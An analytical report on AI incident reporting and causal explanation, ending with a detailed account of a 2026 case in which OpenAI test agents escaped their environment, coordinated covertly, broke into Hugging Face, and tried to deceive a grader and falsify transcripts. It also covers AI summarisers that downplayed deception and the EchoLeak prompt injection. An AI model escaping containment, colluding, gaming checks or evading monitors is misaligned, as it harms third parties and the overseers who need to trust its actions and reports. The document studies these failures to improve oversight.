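The right-hand column is the fairer test of the warnings, and it shows no significant overall benefit. With only about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these than people with no AI, and the warnings removed that disadvantage.

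In the fake-review task, the warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult items. This is surprising because there were only two possible answers, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the warnings weren't actionable enough, since people didn't know whether to override the AI. An operator might do better with the instruction "send late returns to a supervisor" than with the warning "the agent is unreliable on late returns".

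The warnings also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how willing they were to use it again. This is mildly reassuring for a company worried that disclosing failures will put users off. It also means a safety team can't judge whether a warning works by asking users how they feel about the system.

### Can a model explain its own failures?

A tester who asks an AI agent why it paid a refund may be tempted to report its answer as the cause. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do next. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

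| Average result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Each percentage comes from 700 predictions. If these were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points either way, so the 2-point improvement in accuracy could easily be chance. Part of the rise in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

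The results varied with how the researchers produced the related question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when they added background facts to the original question, didn't change when Llama 3.3 wrote the related question, and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote it. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the related question. They sometimes misled people with a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

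The explanations helped language models much more than they helped people making the same kind of prediction. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, across a larger set of questions and explanations. A company that tests its failure reports on a language model could therefore greatly overestimate how much the reports will help a person.

The refund agent might say it refunded the kettle because "the policy allows returns within 60 days". This would be a useful clue, since an engineer could search the shop's files for such a policy. It belongs with the evidence in the report, labelled as the agent's own account. The testers could also use the volunteers' task to check the report. They could give the deployment lead ten new refund requests, ask which the agent is likely to get wrong, and then run the agent on them.

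## At what level do incident reports ask for causes?

Under most AI incident-reporting schemes, reporters describe the effect first and the cause later, if at all. A company whose system has hurt someone may have only days to tell a regulator, while a red team can usually delay its report until it has tested a suspected cause.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the incident report forms that public bodies and researchers have proposed, and finds that they treat causes very differently. This is partly because nobody has settled whether a report only needs to flag an incident that deserves investigation or should contain enough information to explain it.

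### Two causal questions in one EU form

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for systems such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The company that supplies the system has to describe "what went wrong with the system", the effects, and the "likely causality". It also gives its preliminary conclusions and lists the investigations it still plans. It doesn't have to discuss "possible root causes" until the final report.

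"Likely causality" could mean whether the system caused the harm or what caused the system to fail. The provider's duty to report depends on the first. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

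The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that a malfunction is causal if the harm would not have occurred in that form without it. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could establish that link without knowing why the system misread the scan. So one provider might answer the question about causality with "the doctor relied on the AI's reading" and another with "the training images came from a different scanner". Both answers would be reasonable, but a regulator couldn't compare them. Sidhu and colleagues would replace the phrase with a list of factors to consider, such as the data, the model and how people used the system.

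The deadline shortens to ten days after a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may meet the deadline with an incomplete first report. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so it must often act before anyone knows the root cause.

These duties probably have no practical effect yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, amendments in July 2026 moved the main high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it may still apply from August 2026. But the delayed sections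 include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and until those rules apply, providers may have nothing to report.

### Chains of events and short statements

The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code requires a first report to cover the harm, the model involved, the available evidence and the chain of events that led to the incident. The root cause analysis, which can come later, covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Developers send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

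A chain of events is a useful level of explanation for a first report. "The agent retrieved an expired returns policy and then paid the refund" gives the order of events without claiming that the policy caused the payment. The code also has developers recommend actions for the authorities, which at least makes developers consider what the authorities have the power to do.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires much less and does not require developers to report the cause. After a "critical safety incident", a developer of the most powerful models must report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The report is due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

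A developer may need a causal explanation to decide whether it must report an incident. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increase catastrophic risk. Telling deception from a habit left over from training can take a long investigation. A cautious developer would report early, but another could use a strict definition of deception to report nothing. Defining the incident by what the model did, such as avoiding a monitor or altering its records, would make it harder to avoid reporting in this way.

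The other three kinds require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and a March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The New York law uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one. Illinois followed with its own law in mid-2026. It is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor may be able to question a developer's explanation, which is not possible with a short statement alone.

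California's rules could soon change. A September order calls for new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and the state has announced its next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the remaining tasks include deciding how to triage incident information and making sure that the government receives enough of it. KPMG (2026) warns that federal policy might also override some state laws.

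The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a more analytical form with 29 criteria. People filing a report indicate whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, select categories such as overreliance, misuse or human error, and can add failures in the data, model or system.

| Scheme | First report due | Causal information at first | Causal information later |
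|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft form, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | "Likely causality" | Possible root causes |
| EU code, general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | Chain of events | Root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours or 15 days | None | None required |
| OECD framework | No deadline | Type of cause, with detailed categories | No separate stage |

None of these schemes requires a description of the model's internals, such as which features were active. That seems right for a first report, since few regulators could use such a description and few developers could produce one in 15 days.

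### Databases built from news reports

Public databases start from even less information. Many of the cases in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor come from news reports. Journalists can often find out who was hurt and which company was responsible, but they rarely see the system's logs.

Some databases still assign causes. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database records the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each label "known" or "potential". The database hosts several schemes because reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to every case.

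*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of how little information these labels can contain. Luda, a Korean chatbot, made offensive remarks about minority groups, and the database lists the cause as "distributional bias". With the company's records, an investigator might have learned that the people rating the chatbot's replies in training had received poor instructions. An engineer could rewrite those instructions, but can't do much with "distributional bias".

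Broad labels can also make different failures look the same. In one of the paper's examples, the same vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database could easily list both under the same harm and technical cause. Those labels would be enough for counting injuries in car crashes, but an engineer would have to investigate each accident from scratch.

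### A causal framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** are properties that the agent has wherever people use it. They include its training data, the feedback and learning methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
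- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear task, a tool that doesn't work or a misleading document.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the causal chain, because system and contextual factors produce them.

One improper refund by the shop's AI agent could involve all three:

| Group | Possible cause | Evidence that would help | Who can act on it |
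|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding doesn't filter out expired documents | System documentation, change logs, the scaffolding's own logs | The agent's supplier |
| Contextual | The old returns policy is still in the shop's files | A record of what the agent retrieved | The shop |
| Cognitive | The agent treats the old policy as current | Its chain of thought and its actions | Whoever writes its instructions or trains it |

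These causes are compatible, and removing any one of them might have prevented the refund. Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing categories that help people find a correction. That is also a good test for choosing a level of abstraction.

The third group is the hardest to establish. Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in behaviour and deny that the terms imply human-like thought. But behaviour often can't distinguish an agent that overlooked the policy's date from one that saw it and drew the wrong conclusion, and a chain of thought isn't always faithful to the agent's reasoning. The same problem arose with EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let an outsider obtain private data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant by hiding instructions in an email. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised that they came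 from someone else and followed them anyway.

To settle such questions, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report contain the exact model and system version, basic facts about each tool, and logs with personal details removed. The developer would keep the full logs and hand them over if someone investigated. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to rerun the agent or examine the model's internals. An explanation in terms of those internals would normally become possible only at that stage.

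By then the evidence may be gone. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If the shop discovered an improper refund six weeks later, its supplier might have no record of what the agent had read. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent can do more damage, for example if it can spend a user's money.

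Repairs can also destroy evidence. The AI Act requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. Examples in the European Commission's draft guidance include updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the shop should still save a copy of the old policy before deleting it.

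### Medical devices: a separate code for each level

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with this problem for much longer. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, publishes lists of standard codes for reports of harm. The lists cover different levels of the same event. An invented case of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, might look like this:

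| What the code describes | The pump |
|---|---|
| The problem with the device | It delivered too much of the drug |
| The component involved | The control software |
| The type of investigation | Tests on the actual pump |
| What the investigation found | A software fault |
| The conclusion about the cause | The design |
| The patient's symptoms | Low blood pressure |
| The effect on the patient's health | A longer stay in hospital |

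Separate codes let a regulator search for all overdoses regardless of cause, or all design faults regardless of effect. They also make corrections easier. If the manufacturer first blames the nurse and later finds the software fault, it changes the finding and the conclusion but leaves the record of the overdose alone. If the form had a single box for "what happened and why", nobody could tell which part had changed.

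The manufacturer can also record that it hasn't established a cause, or that no existing code fits. A form for AI incidents should allow both answers. Several reports with no suitable code might be the first sign of a new kind of failure.

### The test car in Tempe

Air accident reports separate the levels by chapter. Under international rules, investigators set out the factual record first, then their analysis, their conclusions about causes, and their recommendations. A reader who disagrees about the cause can still rely on the facts. Ezell and colleagues also describe an aviation scheme that sorts human causes into four levels, from the unsafe act itself, through the conditions behind it and the supervision, to the organisation.

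The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some road crashes in much the same way. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her:

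| Seconds before impact | Classification |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms.

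The second explanation is that the design of Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. An overseer can learn much more about the next crash from this failure condition than from the list of classifications, because it shows that anyone on foot in the middle of a road was at risk, with or without a bicycle.

The third concerns supervision. The operator had been watching a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had recordings from inside the cars but rarely used them to check on its operators, and it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

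The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB made six recommendations.

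| Explanation | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The classification kept changing, and each change discarded the object's history | Changing the software to keep the history. Uber reported changes to its software after the crash, and the NTSB made no recommendation about classification. |
| The design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Uber should finish setting up a safety management system, which would include finding and controlling such risks. |
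| The operator was distracted, and Uber rarely checked | The same system at Uber. Arizona should require test applicants to plan for inattentive operators. The federal road safety agency should check that companies monitor them. |
| Arizona did not review safety plans before allowing tests | Arizona should have experts assess applications. The federal agency should make safety self-assessments compulsory. The association of state vehicle administrators should tell other states about the crash. |

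The most technical explanation doesn't directly support any of the six recommendations, but it was part of the evidence that Uber hadn't controlled the known limits of its software. A company that read only the list of classifications might improve its software's recognition of bicycles and keep testing with one unsupervised operator in each car.

The sentence about the probable cause would also mislead anyone who read it alone, because it names the operator, while every recommendation is addressed to an organisation. The NTSB was justified in calling her inattention a cause, since it concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But replacing her would have done little to keep the next operator attentive, because the job would have been just as dull and just as unsupervised.

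### How much should the first report explain?

The most urgent decisions after the crash didn't depend on its cause. Uber stopped its road tests almost immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test eight days later. Both decisions required knowing only that a test car had killed someone and that similar cars were still on the road.

About two months after the crash, the NTSB published a preliminary report that gave no probable cause. It already described the changing classifications and included the operator's statement that she had not used her phones until after the crash. The final report, published 20 months after the crash, established that she had been streaming video. If a root cause had been required within 15 days, whoever filled in the form might well have blamed only the software.

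This favours a simple first report, if it keeps observations apart from suspicions. Sidhu and colleagues do this in their proposed template by instructing reporters to describe what the system observably did and "avoid causal explanations", then give suspected factors in a later section. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. For factors they have only a box for "unknown", so a lucky guess and a tested explanation can look identical. Adding a line for the evidence behind each factor would fix this.

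Postponing the explanation of a cause has its own risks. The EU code's final deadline falls 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a developer that stops the harm in a day could face that deadline long before it finishes a difficult investigation. In California, the state may never receive an explanation unless it asks for one. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn about their own failures.

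A suspected cause can also be urgent for other organisations, such as the 60 other shops that use the same refund agent. A first report should therefore include any suspected cause that could affect another user's system, and label it as a suspicion.

### Codes or narrative?

Codes are easier for regulators to process than narratives because they can be counted instead of read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a form made up of open questions may produce uninformative answers if it gives reporters too little guidance. Codes at least ensure that every reporter addresses the same points.

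Fixed lists of causes also force reporters to choose. A reporter given one box for the cause would probably have filed the Tempe crash under operator distraction, and an engineer searching for classification failures would never have found it. Letting reporters select several causes solves that problem, but lists also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that under a list of AI methods drawn up before the current generation of models, most incidents would now be classed as "other". Changing the list makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

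Reporters sometimes choose the wrong code even when a patient has died. In a 2021 study, Lalani and colleagues found, by searching the narratives of US medical-device reports, thousands in which the patient had died but the reporter had chosen another category, such as injury or malfunction.

It is probably best to require codes for the harm, the system and its version, which a reporter usually knows, and to leave the codes for causes until someone has investigated. Every report should also contain a narrative. Sidhu and colleagues want reports in machine-readable formats so that researchers can add finer categories later, and they cite work that used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. Inferring causes this way could save a regulator a lot of reading, but it can't replace missing evidence. A language model given the sentence "the agent refunded an order from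 45 days ago" may well suggest an outdated policy as the cause, but only the retrieval log can show whether the agent had read one.

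## What did different accounts of the Hugging Face incident let overseers do?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had come across the agents' behaviour three times in the preceding weeks. They described it differently each time, and the work always continued or soon restarted.

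The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and it ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

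Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They also found they could leave each other messages in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and what they did

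| Date in 2026 | What people had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A network alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | Took the service offline, repaired and rebuilt it, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
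| 19–20 July | Unusual account activity, then credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym, told Hugging Face, and began shutting down the models |

Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, although the leaders responsible for the July response apparently didn't know what they were wiping. On 8 July the agents found another way onto the internet and started a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

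Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents only on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

Two companies could tell from a list of stolen credentials, but not from a phrase like "unusual account activity", that they were investigating the same event. Such a list is about the least abstract description of an incident possible, and no safety committee would want to read it. A report that leaves out these identifiers to be readable should at least say who holds them.

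### Did the description cause the wrong decision?

One possible explanation for the July restart is that people had described the problem as a compromised software service. Someone who hears that description will repair the service, as OpenAI did. Its staff removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could request from the service. The description was accurate, and it would have been acceptable on an incident form that requires only a short, plain description.

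A description of the behaviour would instead have raised the question of whether agents that were cooperating to get round their restrictions, when they should have been working alone, would do it again by another route. These agents did so within about a day. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the first board and the unintended internet access existed, so the repair closed one route without changing what the model had learned to do.

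The June responders had the behavioural description, which is a problem for this explanation. They knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network, and still advised that the run could continue. The team that saw an agent using the board in May had a similar description. The software description led to firmer action than the behavioural one, since in July OpenAI took the service offline and, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), paused a number of evaluations. That comparison isn't quite fair, because by July the agents had also caused an outage.

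Any explanation of the June advice is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published what the responders wrote, whom they told or why they thought it safe to continue. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the responders may have been reassured when they traced a suspicious alert to it. They may also have had no rule for when to stop a run, or may have thought the decision was someone else's.

Scope may have mattered as much as vocabulary. In May a team saw one agent using the board, and in June the responders dealt with one evaluation. Each had an instance, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone put the two together. Someone who had done so would have known that the behaviour had appeared a month apart, which makes it look much less like a quirk of one test. A useful note in June might have read:

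> Agents that are supposed to work separately are exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network. Another team saw the same thing in May. We don't know how many agents are involved or whether they learned this in training. If they did learn it in training, closing this route won't stop them. Someone with authority over the training runs should decide whether to continue them.

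Even that note would have needed to reach the right person. OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. Better wording alone could have been enough if the leaders knew about the board and didn't see why it mattered, but if they had never heard of it, somebody would also have had to send them the note.

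The level of description therefore probably contributed to the July decision, but it can't explain the June one. The June case is better evidence for having rules about how to act on a description. OpenAI's planned changes are consistent with this. It is listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specifying which teams must respond and who may stop a run or approve a restart.

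For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued unless someone gave a reason to stop it. But the new rule applies only if a person or program has classed the alert as severe. If the June alert had been described as "network scan during a hacking evaluation", it might not have qualified.

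OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' chains of thought would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging, but paging the team does not by itself pause the agents. The alert of 27 June also reached responders, two weeks before the break-in.

### Three accounts published on the same day

On 26 August OpenAI released its technical report and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its own investigation the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

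| | OpenAI: technical report | OpenAI: blog post | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The order of events, the security weaknesses, and the behaviour that training rewarded | The same in less detail, plus how agents reasoned and influenced each other | Why agents joined in, how they divided the work, and how they tried to fool the scorer |
| Remedies it supports | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, changes to training, escalation rules | Training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust each other's instructions | Removing impossible tasks, giving agents a way to report problems, checking transcripts for tampering |
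| Scope | April to late July. Review of how staff handled early signs still under way | The same | Mostly 7 to 13 July. Excludes origins in training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |
| Access | The company's own records, with outside advisers checking key findings | The same, with extracts that OpenAI chose | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and interviews. No access to the main model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information |

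The remedies in the last column are inferences from METR's findings, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover remedies.

OpenAI made its most urgent decisions without waiting for any of these accounts. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July, when it knew what the agents had done but not yet why. The August accounts matter more for deciding what to repair and restart. OpenAI had also paused some training of models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

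OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post that they "should have". A regulator who reads "could" learns only that there was an opportunity to act sooner, while one who reads "should" sees OpenAI admit a mistake and has a reason to ask who made it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the milder "could" version.

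### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer?

Early reports described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR found that most of the agents no longer needed them. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had been told that they would fail unless they used one particular flaw, and a paper they had read about the benchmark led them to expect a check. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked, so they could make their answers look legitimate.

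OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

METR had AI systems tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the break-in during the busiest hour:

| Apparent reason, with overlaps | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
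| Direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the same systems picked one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The general finding is better supported. OpenAI's blog post also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, because they thought the answer alone wouldn't pass.

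The two motives call for different fixes. Keeping solutions off the internet would deter an agent that wants to steal them, but would do little about one that already has the answer and wants to disguise how it got it. OpenAI plans to use more graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. METR found that merely believing in such a grader led hundreds of agents to look for ways to deceive it, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI's plan to also reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely seems more promising, since it gives a stuck agent something else to do.

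METR's account also suggests a fix that doesn't require explaining the agents' motives. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, and many of them noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to do it. An engineer could give agents a simple reporting channel and measure whether they use it.

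The accounts seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the record differ from what happened. All of these changes were small, obvious tests. The two statements may concern different logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither text reconciles them. A safety committee that relies on transcripts should ask which logs OpenAI meant.

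### Does OpenAI's account leave out the models' reasoning?

One complaint about the technical report is that it reveals almost nothing about what the models were thinking. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that the report contained neither the prompt OpenAI gave the agents nor the striking messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference earlier in August. The complaint is nearly right, but the report quotes one message, in which an agent asks others for a missing file, and paraphrases some reasoning.

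The complaint doesn't hold for OpenAI's account as a whole. The blog post quotes 15 extracts from agents' chains of thought and seven messages from the board. Several of them would affect an overseer's choice of remedy. In one case, an agent planning to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

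Someone who knew only that the agents communicated without permission would want to cut the connection between them. The extract also shows that an agent with the right objection dropped it when another agent told it to proceed. That supports training agents to distrust instructions from unverified sources, which would help even where agents have to talk to each other.

The blog post also quotes agents that refused to join the attack, but it gives no count, so a reader could take either joining or refusing as typical. METR gives some of the missing proportions, reporting that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. OpenAI allowed METR only 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, so METR paraphrased others.

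Nobody has published the reasoning of the people involved. A committee that wants to prevent another decision like the one in June would learn more from a few sentences of the responders' notes than from another page of agents' messages.

### The summary that left out the deception

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. METR's researchers therefore relied on AI agents to search them and write up what they found. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check.

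One write-up concerned an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its analysis "substantially misleading".

The researchers then asked another AI analyst to review the case. It replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, since the agent had approval from the message board and, for all the agent knew, from the code's owner. But the board consisted of other agents, many of them taking part in the same break-in. To excuse the agent because they consented is to accept the agents' own view of who could give permission. METR saw this fairly often, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol would uncritically side with the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no sign that either analyst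 was lying.

A summary can mislead in this way without containing a false sentence. Here are two invented versions:

- An agent proposed a code change labelled as temporary diagnostics.
- An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change, and labelled it as diagnostics so that it would look harmless.

A deployment lead would probably skip the first account and might stop a release over the second. The first is shorter and uses plain task vocabulary, so it looks like good reporting, but it claims too little. Earlier sections described explanations that claim too much, such as calling a model deceptive when it may only have a habit. Claiming too little is harder for a reader to notice because nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing.

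The AI analysts also made more ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Small changes in a question also greatly changed the numbers. One search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. An overseer given either percentage without the definition would have little idea what it meant.

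METR describes one misleading summary in detail but doesn't say how often such errors occurred. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the researchers still thought a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, they also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

Overseers who depend on machine-written summaries can ask whose credentials the agent used, who had given permission, and whether the label matched the action, since these facts are hard to soften. They can have a person read the original passage for every serious case and for a random sample of those the summariser called harmless. A second AI reader should preferably be a different model working from the transcript, because one that starts from the first summary may repeat its omissions. It would also help to mix a few episodes that people have already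 judged deceptive into the summariser's input and count how many it describes as deceptive.

The same weakness could affect the monitoring that OpenAI is expanding. Its monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff, who have 30 minutes to decide whether a severe alert is false. A charitable description of the agent's behaviour could persuade them that a real alert is false. OpenAI reports that the monitors in its review did very well on records of the incident, but it had used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on a new kind of failure.

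### Motives and their origin in training

In July, before its investigation began, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agents acting against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It had already documented 44 incidents at several companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. It also wanted independent researchers to lead the work or at least review it.

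"Motive" needs the same care as "intends", but the request is practical because engineers need to know which part of training to change, and a safety committee needs to know whether a new model with similar training is likely to behave the same way.

METR asked to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data. It added that retraining without particular parts of the data would help to show what those parts had caused. For its own investigation, it received transcripts and spoke at some length to nine researchers. It could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to OpenAI's own researchers, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

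OpenAI investigated that part. It found that agents had earned rewards in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when models that had learned to work in teams also did so when they were supposed to work alone.

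This account is plausible and fits how quickly the agents rebuilt their board, but it rests on trends within a training run. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it removed the suspect tasks and retrained. The account that blamed malformed data for Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies lacked the same kind of test. Removing tasks that reward break-ins is sensible whether or not they caused this incident. Restarting a large training run is a harder decision, because it depends on how much of the behaviour would remain without those tasks.

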